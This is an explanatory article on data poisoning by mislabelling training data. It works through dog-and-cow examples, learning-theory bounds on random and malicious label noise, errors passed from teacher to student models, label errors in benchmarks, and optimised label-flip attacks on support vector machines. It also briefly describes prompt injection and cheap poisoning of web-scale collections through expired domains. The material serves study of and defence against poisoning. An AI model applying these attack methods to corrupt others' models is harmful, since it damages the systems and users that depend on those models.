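# Data Poisoning with Mislabelled Training Data, and How Errors Pass from One AI Model to the Next

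## How a classifier learns from labels, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding to a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. The simplest method is to use wrong labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "dog" for a photograph or "malicious" for a computer file. A model trained on enough dogs labelled "cow" will answer "cow" when shown a dog. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as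 "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search.

### Two thousand pictures

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. Suppose a company wants one that tells dogs from cows. It collects 1,000 pictures of each, and someone labels every picture correctly.

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) used 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, so each image became a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. These values, or quantities that a model computes from them, are the picture's features. The label is also a number, such as 0 for dog and 1 for cow.

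Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has one adjustable weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total *s* into a probability *p* that the picture shows a cow:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄ + *b*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Training can start with every weight at zero, which gives *p* = 0.5 for every picture. A loss function then measures how far each answer is from the label. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If a picture is labelled "dog" and has *p* = 0.05, the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.95, so the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. The finished model classifies pictures with *s* above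 zero as cows and pictures with *s* below zero as dogs. The decision boundary is where *s* is exactly zero. In logistic regression this boundary is flat, but a neural network, which chains many such calculations, can bend its boundary around individual pictures.

A model can memorise its training pictures, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it can classify new ones. The company therefore sets aside 200 dog pictures and 200 cow pictures before training. It trains the model on the other 1,600 and counts how many of the 400 the model classifies correctly. Khan and Abusager split their data in the same proportion, with 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing.

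### A wrong label is something to fit

The training procedure uses only pixel values, weights, and a column of zeros and ones, none of which refers to dogs. If someone swapped every label in the collection, including those of the held-out pictures, training would take the same steps with the signs reversed and end at the same loss and test accuracy. The model would answer "cow" for each dog it would otherwise have got right. The figures the company routinely computes would all look normal, so somebody would have to look at the pictures to discover the swap.

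The model learns from a wrong label in the same way as from a correct one. Suppose the half-trained model gives a dog picture a probability of *p* = 0.05 of being a cow. The loss is about 0.05 if the picture is labelled "dog" and −ln 0.05, or about 3, if it is labelled "cow". In logistic regression, a picture's pull on the weights is proportional to the gap between *p* and the label, which is 0.05 for "dog" and 0.95 for "cow". The wrong label therefore pulls nineteen times as hard, and it moves the model towards "cow" for this picture and any others that share its features. Correctly labelled dogs pull the other way, so the outcome depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

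Neural networks can fit even random labels, a finding that surprised even specialists. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, as it had with the true labels. Its accuracy on the test pictures was 9.78%, about what blind guessing would give, compared with 85.75% after training on true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

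The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that deep models do not inherently distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. That seems right, with two qualifications. First, one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tried failed to fit random labels once they added a penalty on large weights. Second, a network that can memorise random labels can still learn a real pattern when the labels contain one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this as the central puzzle, since the same networks do well on new pictures after training on true labels. A collection with a few wrong labels among many right ones lies somewhere between entirely random and entirely true labels.

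### Who can touch the data

Few companies take their own training pictures. Most copy them from the web, buy them, or accept uploads, so anyone who can put a picture where the collecting program will find it can add a training example. Some of the largest public collections are more exposed because they are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys a listed domain after it expires decides what pictures appear there. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, says an effective attack on a similar collection, COYO-700M, could cost as little as $60.

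Employees, paid online workers, outside experts or software then label the pictures. A dishonest worker at this stage can change labels without altering any pictures. An outsider usually cannot change the labels, but may still be able to poison the data. The University of Maryland's *What are poisoning attacks?* describes an attacker who leaves a doctored image on the web, waits for a program to collect it, and lets an honest expert label it.

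The company then filters the collection, removing duplicates, blurred shots and anything that looks out of place. Outsiders have no access at this stage, but they can prepare pictures that will pass the filter. Insiders and network intruders can edit the stored files, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises companies to guard data against both from the moment it arrives.

Cinà and colleagues describe several ways the company can train its model. It can train from scratch on its own collection. It can download a model that somebody else trained and adjust it on the dog and cow pictures, which is called fine-tuning, but the downloaded model may already have faults. Or it can hand the whole job to an outside firm, which can then alter the data, the labels and the training program. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, model poisoning, for tampering with a model's weights directly.

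People usually trust the held-out pictures too much. These pictures normally come from the same pile as the rest, so if someone mislabels dogs before the company splits the pile, about a fifth of the wrong labels end up in the test set. The test then marks the model correct when it repeats the error on those pictures.

### What poisoning is not

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model and leaves the training data unchanged. For example, changing the pixels of one dog picture can make an unpoisoned model label it "cow", but the model still labels the next dog picture correctly. A poisoned model's error is in its weights, so it recurs until someone repairs or retrains the model.

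Prompt injection affects models that follow written instructions. A web page about a dog might contain the hidden sentence "describe this animal as a cow", and a chatbot that a user has asked to summarise the page might comply. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Delete the sentence and the error disappears, because the weights never changed. (If a company later collects that page as training data, the same sentence could act as poison.)

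Accidental error is harder to separate from poisoning. A tired worker who labels a calf "dog" leaves the same record as a saboteur, and the training program treats both records identically. Wrong labels that arise without an attacker are called label noise. They collect where pictures are hard to read or workers are careless, whereas an attacker can put wrong labels where they do the most damage. The NIST taxonomy leaves out accidental flaws, which makes sense for a catalogue of attacks. A company that finds forty dogs labelled "cow" may never learn whether the cause was error or attack, but it has to correct the labels either way.

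### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can change

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower overall accuracy until the classifier is no longer worth using. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause one chosen error while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A backdoor is a learned error that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special kind of targeted poisoning, while Cinà and colleagues list them separately. Listing them separately is more useful because an attacker who plants a backdoor must also be able to put the trigger on later inputs, whereas an attacker who wants one particular dog misidentified in an ordinary photograph doesn't need to alter the photograph.

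The aims also differ in how visible they are. When Khan and Abusager flipped 20% of the training labels at random, the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits fell from 90.05% to 83.00%, a drop that would show up in any routine test. When they instead planted a backdoor at the same poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned), accuracy was 89.80%, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.84% of the test images with the trigger. The 98.84% is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wanted. These experiments used small images and simple models, and an outsider could rarely poison 20% of a large collection.

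*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the attacker's powers with two budgets, one limiting how far the attacker may alter the examples and the other how far they may alter the labels. If the budget for examples is zero, the attacker is limited to label flipping, which leaves the pictures untouched. A flip turns label *y* into 1 − *y* when there are two classes, and with more classes the attacker can choose among several wrong labels. If the budget for labels is zero, the attacker is limited to clean-label poisoning, in which each altered example has a label that looks correct to a person. A more powerful attacker can replace or add whole examples, including both picture and label.

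| Aim | Change labels | Change pictures | Add examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Flip the labels of 200 pictures drawn at random | Overlay one faint pattern on the dogs and another on the cows, so that training fits the patterns instead of the animals | Upload 200 new pictures with random labels |
| Targeted | Relabel as "cow" the dogs that most resemble one particular greyhound | Retouch some cow pictures so that their features come close to the greyhound's | Upload several photographs of the greyhound labelled "cow" |
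| Backdoor | Relabel as "cow" the dogs that happen to wear a red collar | Put a small white square on some of the cows | Upload dogs with a white square, labelled "cow" |

Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls labels needs only a few mislabelled examples to poison a model's answer for a single target. They say researchers therefore mostly study targeted poisoning under the clean-label restriction, where the attacker has no control over the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed that an attack under this restriction could still control a neural network's answer for one chosen test image without reducing the network's overall performance.

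Papers on poisoning also make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who changes some of the labels in a victim's data before the victim trains a model on it. The attacker succeeds if the model gives the chosen answer for one target that was not in the training data. This attacker knows what type of model the victim will use, but not the loss function, the training procedure or the weights. *Exact Certification* assumes the attacker knows everything, including the weights at every step of training. *SCR* (2026) assumes a malicious contributor who can alter the pictures they supply, and where necessary the labels, but has no control over the model or its training. This contributor is the closest of the three to the stranger who uploads dogs to the company's collection. Assuming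 full knowledge is useful for testing defences against the worst case, but a success rate obtained that way probably overstates what the stranger could do.

### When a model supplies the labels

A model can also assign the labels. The company could run its finished classifier on 10,000 unlabelled farm photographs and store the answers as labels for a new model. A label assigned by a model is called a pseudo-label. The model whose outputs serve as training data is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher's answers or its output probabilities, for instance 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cow. A teacher that mistakes greyhounds for cows will label every greyhound in the new collection "cow", although nobody has tampered with that collection. Unless the attacker was targeting the student from the start, these wrong labels are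 label noise in the strict sense, even though poisoning caused the teacher's mistake. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that inaccurate data can compromise both the models trained on it and any further models built on those.

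## Random labelling mistakes and one-sided mislabelling

The harm done by wrong labels depends on their direction as well as their number. If tired workers mislabel some dogs as cows and a similar number of cows as dogs, the two kinds of mistake pull the classifier in opposite directions and largely cancel. If the workers only mislabel dogs as cows, the mistakes don't cancel, and fewer of them can do more damage.

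### One feature, two bell curves

Suppose the company's classifier receives only one number per picture, *x*, which measures how cow-like the animal looks. Half the pictures show dogs and half show cows. For each animal, *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1, and the mean is −1 for dogs and +1 for cows. The two curves overlap, so any rule based on *x* will make some mistakes.

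Suppose also that the learner is ideal, meaning it has unlimited pictures and can draw a boundary of any shape. At each value of *x*, it learns exactly what share of the pictures are labelled "cow" and answers with whichever label is more common there.

The height of the dog curve at *x* is proportional to e^(−(*x*+1)²/2), and the height of the cow curve to e^(−(*x*−1)²/2). Dividing the second by the first leaves a simple ratio:

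*f*_cow(*x*) / *f*_dog(*x*) = e^(2*x*)

With correct labels, the boundary is at *x* = 0, where the ratio equals 1. The classifier misclassifies dogs that are more than one standard deviation above the dog average, which is 15.9% of them. By symmetry, it also misclassifies 15.9% of cows.

Now let the workers mislabel 20% of all pictures at random, dogs and cows alike. The pictures labelled "cow" at *x* are 80% of the cows there and 20% of the dogs, and the pictures labelled "dog" are the rest:

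0.8 *f*_cow + 0.2 *f*_dog = 0.8 *f*_dog + 0.2 *f*_cow, so *f*_cow = *f*_dog and *x* = 0

The boundary has not moved, so the ideal learner makes the same mistakes as before, and only its confidence changes. Where it would have given "cow" a probability of *p*, it now gives 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which never exceeds 0.8.

Next let the workers label every cow correctly but call a share *r* of the dogs cows, again picking the dogs at random. The two groups are equally common where

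*f*_cow + *r* *f*_dog = (1 − *r*) *f*_dog, so e^(2*x*) = 1 − 2*r* and *x* = ½ ln(1 − 2*r*)

For *r* = 0.2, the boundary is at ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.26. This is only 0.74 standard deviations above the dog average, so the classifier now mistakes 22.8% of dogs for cows. The boundary is 1.26 standard deviations below the cow average, so the classifier mistakes 10.5% of cows for dogs.

| Share of dogs labelled "cow" | Boundary | Dogs called cows | Cows called dogs | Total error |
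|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | −0.11 | 18.7% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| 20% | −0.26 | 22.8% | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| 30% | −0.46 | 29.4% | 7.2% | 18.3% |
| 40% | −0.80 | 42.3% | 3.6% | 22.9% |
| 50% | none | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In a collection of 2,000 pictures, there are 400 wrong labels when the mistakes are random and 200 when they are one-sided. The random mistakes don't move the classifier's boundary, but the one-sided mistakes raise its error on dogs by almost seven percentage points. Total error rises by less than one point because the classifier also gets better at recognising cows. A company that tracks only overall accuracy could easily attribute such a small rise to chance.

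The result changes abruptly in the last row, where half of the dogs are labelled "cow". The two labels are then equally common among dogs at every value of *x*, and the real cows make "cow" the more common label everywhere, so the learner calls every animal a cow.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

The 50% limit also appears in a much more general result from Angluin and Laird (1988), *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is entirely correct. Each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

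Take a candidate rule that misjudges a share *d* of all inputs. It disagrees with a recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong:

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, and with enough examples the difference can be detected. At exactly one half, the labels are coin flips and contain no information.

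Learning from labels with random errors takes more data. The number of examples that Angluin and Laird show to be sufficient grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². By that formula, a learner needs 2.8 times as many examples as it would with clean labels if 20% of the labels are wrong, 25 times as many if 40% are wrong, and 100 times as many if 45% are wrong. The learner doesn't have to know η in advance, because it can use the lowest disagreement rate on the list as an estimate. Finding the best rule may still take an infeasible amount of computing, even for some very simple families of rules.

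This setting has a perfect rule, but the dog and cow curves don't because they overlap. If they didn't, randomly mislabelling dogs as cows wouldn't harm an ideal learner until half the dogs were mislabelled, because most dogs at any given *x* would still have the right label. The boundary moves only because real cows are mixed in with the dogs near it. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) quote a 1992 formula by Gábor Lugosi that also leaves the error at zero when a perfect rule exists. It multiplies the best achievable error by 1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β)), where α and β are the shares of wrong labels in the two classes. The factor is 1 when the shares are equal. Priebe and colleagues present the result as the learner's final error, but it is better read as an upper limit. With 20% of dogs and no cows mislabelled, it gives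 26.4%, compared with the 16.6% calculated above.

Angluin and Laird also show that the rule that best fits the labels can be wrong when some examples are mislabelled more often than others. In their example, adapted to the farm, a tenth of the dogs are greyhounds. Workers mislabel 60% of the greyhounds and 48% of the other dogs. The average error rate is 49.2%, which is below half, but the best-fitting rule classifies every greyhound as a cow.

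An adversary who chooses examples can do far more with far fewer. In a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each example is honest with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary picks both the picture and the label. The correct rule then disagrees with at most a share η of the examples. A rule with error *e* disagrees with at least *e*(1 − η) of them, because it fails on that share of honest ones. To be sure of telling the two apart, the learner needs η < *e*(1 − η), which rearranges to

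η < *e* / (1 + *e*)

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learning method can exceed this limit, however much computing power or data it has. Keeping error to at most 10% therefore requires keeping malicious examples below 9.1%, and for 1% error the limit is just under 1%. Random errors, by contrast, can approach 50% whatever the target error.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. For example, one of two unfamiliar breeds, A and B, might be a dog and the other a kind of cattle. In the first situation, A is the dog. Of 1,000 correctly labelled dog pictures, 900 show ordinary dogs and 100 show breed A, and the adversary adds 100 pictures of breed B labelled "dog". In the second situation, B is the dog and the adversary adds 100 pictures of breed A instead. Either way, the pictures labelled "dog" include 900 of ordinary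 dogs, 100 of A and 100 of B. The adversary treats the pictures labelled "cow" in the same way. The learner can only guess which breed is the dog, and if it guesses wrong it misidentifies 10% of dogs. The adversary supplied 100 of the 1,100 pictures labelled "dog", or 9.1%.

This is the worst case for both the mixture of animals and the adversary's choices. However, Kearns and Li also show that, for the finite families of rules they study, a learner that nearly minimises disagreements will succeed if the share of malicious examples stays below a quarter of the target error. Still, the adversary in the example added only ordinary photographs with wrong labels. It was enough to choose which animals to mislabel, which the next section discusses.

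### Limited data and limited models

The company has only 800 pictures of dogs and 800 of cows to train on. If workers have a 20% chance of mislabelling each picture, they will label about 160 dogs as cows and about 160 cows as dogs, but the two counts will typically differ by a dozen or so. The errors therefore cancel only approximately, and a flexible model can also bend its boundary to fit individual mislabelled pictures.

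A model that is too rigid has a different problem. Linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method, summarises each labelled group by its average and assumes that both groups are equally spread out. Suppose 20% of the dogs carry the label "cow". The average *x* of the "cow" group falls from 1 to 0.67, its spread grows, and it now makes up 60% of the collection. Even with unlimited data, the method then places the boundary at −0.49 instead of −0.26, and 30.5% of dogs come out as cows. The ideal learner's 22.8% is thus an optimistic figure for a simple model. (Random mistakes in both directions still leave the boundary at 0 here, because the whole problem remains symmetrical.)

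The loss function also affects how much harm wrong labels do. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates a known result about symmetric losses, whose sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model outputs. With unlimited data, a classifier that is optimal for uniformly noisy labels under such a loss is also optimal for clean ones. The usual logarithmic loss is not symmetric. If the possible labels are "cow" and "dog", a model that gives "cow" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 for each label, or 1.39 in total. At a probability of 0.99, the total is 4.6, nearly all of it from "dog". Wrong labels that the model confidently rejects therefore still have the outsized effect described earlier.

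How much this matters depends on the classifier. When Khan and Abusager flipped 20% of the labels on the MNIST handwritten digits, spreading the errors evenly over the other nine classes, logistic regression lost the seven points already mentioned. A linear support vector machine, another method with flat boundaries, lost 4.95, and a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (100 in this case), lost only 0.75. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, logistic regression lost 5.00 points, the support vector machine 6.00 and the random forest 0.20.

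In theory, an ideal learner would lose no accuracy from such noise, so the linear models' losses come from limited data, limited flexibility or both. Logistic regression had to set 7,840 weights from only 8,000 images, so it could easily fit random errors. A vote among trees probably averages out many of those errors. Small differences in the results aren't reliable, because Khan and Abusager used one random seed and 2,000 test images. The forest, for example, scored slightly higher on digits with 10% of labels flipped than with 5%. The gap between the forest and the linear models is much too large to dismiss as chance, although their backdoor attack easily succeeded against the same forest.

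Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, directly compared random labelling mistakes with one-sided ones. They fine-tuned a language model on 2,818 examples to sort messages into categories, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They corrupted the training labels either by picking each wrong label at random from the other options or by always using the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one.

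Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect (a change of −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4). Random errors lowered results by 3.4 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%. When all the errors assigned the confusable option, a 20% error rate lowered results by 7.4 points, more than twice the reduction from random errors at the same rate. The noisy models also became under-confident, much as expected from the formula 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

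These were single runs, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. They also didn't try a fixed but implausible wrong option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of consistent errors from the effect of errors between similar categories.

### Deep networks and heavy random noise

A learner can tolerate more random errors when there are more classes. Suppose it is learning to recognise ten digits and 80% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine other digits. A picture of a 3 then has the label "3" 20% of the time and each wrong label only about 9% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common one. Priebe and colleagues proved that for *K* classes the limit on the share of wrong labels is (*K* − 1)/*K*, or 90% for ten classes, given unlimited data and a network whose estimated probabilities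 converge on the true ones.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, had already come close to that limit in practice. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled digit images and added 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. For any given digit, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and each wrong digit accounted for about 10. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. With 10 random labels per clean one, a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10.

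Their explanation is that the training program averages the adjustments computed from many pictures before it changes the network's weights. Wrong labels chosen at random produce adjustments in different directions, which mostly cancel, while the correct labels produce adjustments that agree. The average is therefore weaker but still mostly in the right direction.

The result depends on the number of correct labels, which Rolnick and colleagues held constant while they added noise. To reach 90% accuracy on digit recognition, the network needed about 2,000 clean examples when each came with 10 noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Replacing good labels with bad ones does more damage than adding bad ones, because it also reduces the number of good labels.

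Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that made some wrong digits more likely than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Bias towards easily confused digits reduced accuracy slightly less than bias towards random ones, which seems to conflict with Khan and Misri's result. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the amount of data and how consistent the errors were. Neither involved an attacker, and Rolnick and colleagues explicitly excluded that case.

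Later work supports the view that the amount of correct data matters. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that a network trained from scratch on small CIFAR datasets steadily lost accuracy as wrong labels increased. A transformer, a newer type of network, was almost unaffected by them when trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. Because the two tests used different networks, the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

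Concentrated errors remain dangerous. When Priebe and colleagues gave every mislabelled digit the label of the next digit, the limit fell from 90% to 50%, because each picture now had only two competing labels. Oyen (2022) showed in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that accuracy can drop even at low noise levels if the errors are concentrated near a decision boundary. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites that research as showing that test accuracy can fall by up to about 20% when 20% of labels are wrong in a class-dependent way.

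A network can also label new pictures well and still memorise wrong labels from its training data. In an experiment from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes were wrong, such as birds labelled as airplanes and deer as horses. After 40 passes through the data, a vision transformer gave the wrong label for at least 99.3% of the mislabelled training pictures that the researchers tracked. A company that used this model to relabel the same pictures would reproduce nearly all the errors.

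### How many labels are wrong in standard collections

Label noise is common even in the collections used to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten of them in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each one, except in the two largest collections with many errors, where they reviewed only a sample. About half of the flagged labels they reviewed were wrong. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST digits to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.90% for the IMDB film reviews and 5.83% for ImageNet's validation pictures, which serve as its test set.

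These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag. For ImageNet, the true figure appears to be about twice as high. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to recheck all 50,000 validation pictures. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures contained objects from several categories, so one label could not describe them fully.

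Even careful people disagree about what counts as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new annotations with a relabelling from 2020. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotations and 15.7% according to the 2020 relabelling, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the pictures. In CIFAR-10's test set, where about 50 people voted on each picture, the majority disagreed with the label for 0.8% of the pictures.

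Northcutt and colleagues found that these mistakes are mostly systematic rather than random, and point out that a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Volkov and colleagues trace many ImageNet labels to the search query that retrieved the picture, which may not match the most prominent object in it. They also found a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, two snakes that non-experts can hardly tell apart. Accidental errors like these involve examples close to the boundary between two classes and often go in the same direction, so the reassuring results for uniform noise only partly apply to them.

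Systematic errors are also harder to notice, because the test pictures usually contain them too. In the dog-and-cow example, suppose 20% of the dogs in the test set are labelled "cow", as in the training set. Predictions from the correct boundary at 0 then differ from 22.7% of the test labels, and predictions from the shifted boundary at −0.26 differ from 22.1%. A company that chose the classifier with the better test score would pick the one that misidentifies more dogs.

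Northcutt and colleagues observed the same reversal in real models. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking on the whole test set, but with a further 6% of mislabelled pictures, the small network ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels.

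When Volkov and colleagues rescored models against the newer annotations, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose by 5.1 points. The accuracy of EVA-02, an image classifier tuned to ImageNet's own labels, rose by 0.05 points. One plausible reason is that EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, and the earlier scoring had counted its answers as correct when it repeated them.

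## Choosing which labels to change

In the two-curve example, mislabelling 200 of the 1,000 dogs at random raised the ideal learner's total error from 15.9% to 16.6%. An attacker who chooses which 200 dogs to mislabel can raise it to 35.9%.

Most random flips are wasted, because flips matter only where they change which label is more common. Suppose the collection has 70 dogs and 30 cows at some value of *x*. If the attacker relabels 10 of the dogs as cows, "dog" still leads by 60 to 40 and the learner's answer stays the same. If the attacker relabels 21, "cow" leads by 51 to 49. The learner then calls all 100 animals cows and makes 70 mistakes instead of 30, so 21 flips add 40 mistakes.

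The attacker should therefore relabel just enough dogs to reverse the majority at some values of *x*, and none elsewhere. If the attacker starts at the old boundary and works towards the more typical dogs, 200 flips move the boundary from 0 to −1.56. The classifier then mistakes 71.2% of dogs for cows, compared with 22.8% after random flips.

This attacker knows both curves exactly and knows how the learner will respond, but a real attacker has to predict what a particular training program will do with the altered labels.

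### One optimisation inside another

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attacker's choice as two nested problems. Let the labels be −1 for dog and +1 for cow. Each training picture has a switch *z*ᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 otherwise, so the label becomes *y*′ᵢ = *y*ᵢ(1 − 2*z*ᵢ). With *V* as the loss function, the attacker's problem is:

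- choose the switches *z* to maximise Σ *V*(*y*, *f*′(*x*)) over the test pictures,
- where *f*′ is the classifier that minimises γ Σ *V*(*y*′ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) + ‖*f*‖² over the training pictures,
- and Σ *c*ᵢ*z*ᵢ ≤ *C*.

The second line describes the company training a classifier to fit the altered labels, with ‖*f*‖² as a penalty on complicated classifiers and γ setting the balance between fit and penalty. The first line is the attacker's goal of making that classifier do as badly as possible on correctly labelled test pictures. The third line limits the flips. Each flip counts *c*ᵢ towards the limit, and *c*ᵢ might be higher for an unmistakable retriever than for a blurred one because a reviewer would be more likely to notice the wrong label.

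The attacker has to train a classifier on each set of flips to judge it exactly. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, so checking them all at a billion training runs per second would take over 200 trillion years. Xiao and colleagues started such a search on a 12-core workstation and stopped it after a month. Choosing flips one by one is quicker but unreliable, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore the value of every other flip. Even the simplest nested problems of this type are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

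Xiao and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem. They looked for altered labels that the original classifier fits badly but a new classifier could fit well. If the company trains on such labels, it will tend to get the new classifier, which will get many of the original labels wrong. Their program allows labels to be partly flipped. It alternates between training a classifier on the current mixture of labels and shifting the flips towards the examples where the new classifier's loss is furthest below the original's. This usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples. The program then fully flips the labels with the largest partial flips until the budget runs out. It may miss the best set of flips, so an attacker could do at least as much damage as the program does, and possibly more.

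### Support vector machines

Much of the early work attacked support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes to leave a wide margin. A kernel function lets the boundary curve. The loss is zero for an example well inside the correct side and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side.

*BadLabel* (2023) traces label flipping back to a 2010 attack on spam filters, in which the attacker labelled harmless emails as spam. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) compared random flips with chosen ones. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the chosen flips worked even against learners trained to be robust. Xiao and colleagues later tested the 2011 paper's noise-resistant support vector machine and found that it withstood random wrong labels but was still badly affected by their own attack.

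Xiao and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing 20 labels to flip among 100 artificial training examples. They chose examples at random, nearest the boundary, furthest from it, or with their program. The table gives the error on 800 test examples.

| Data and boundary | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, flat boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
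| Straight pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, flat boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Flipping the labels nearest the boundary did little here, although this was very effective against the ideal learner. One reason is that the ideal learner only counts labels, whereas a support vector machine's loss on a wrong label rises with distance from the boundary, so a wrong label deep inside the other class shifts the boundary more. The nearest-first rule also flips labels on both sides of the boundary, and their effects partly cancel. The best flips therefore depend on the learner, and an attacker who guesses the wrong type of model may waste most of their flips.

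On ten real data sets with 200 training examples each, Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels had to change before the classifier did no better than a coin toss. With curved boundaries, their program had to change between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the data set, while random flipping had to change between 6.6% and 41.8%. With flat boundaries, flipping the furthest labels took fewer changes than the program on four of the ten data sets and tied with it on a fifth.

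These training sets were tiny, which probably exaggerates the danger. When Xiao and colleagues increased them from 100 to 300 examples, the program had to change a larger share of the labels to attack classifiers with curved boundaries on nine of the ten data sets.

### Changing one answer

An attacker may only want the model to classify one particular greyhound as a cow. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* looks for the smallest number of label changes after which some flat boundary fits every training label and also puts that greyhound on the cow side. The paper proves that this problem is hard too, because a fast method for it would also solve the famous network problem of finding the fewest junctions at which to post guards so that every street has a guard at one or both ends.

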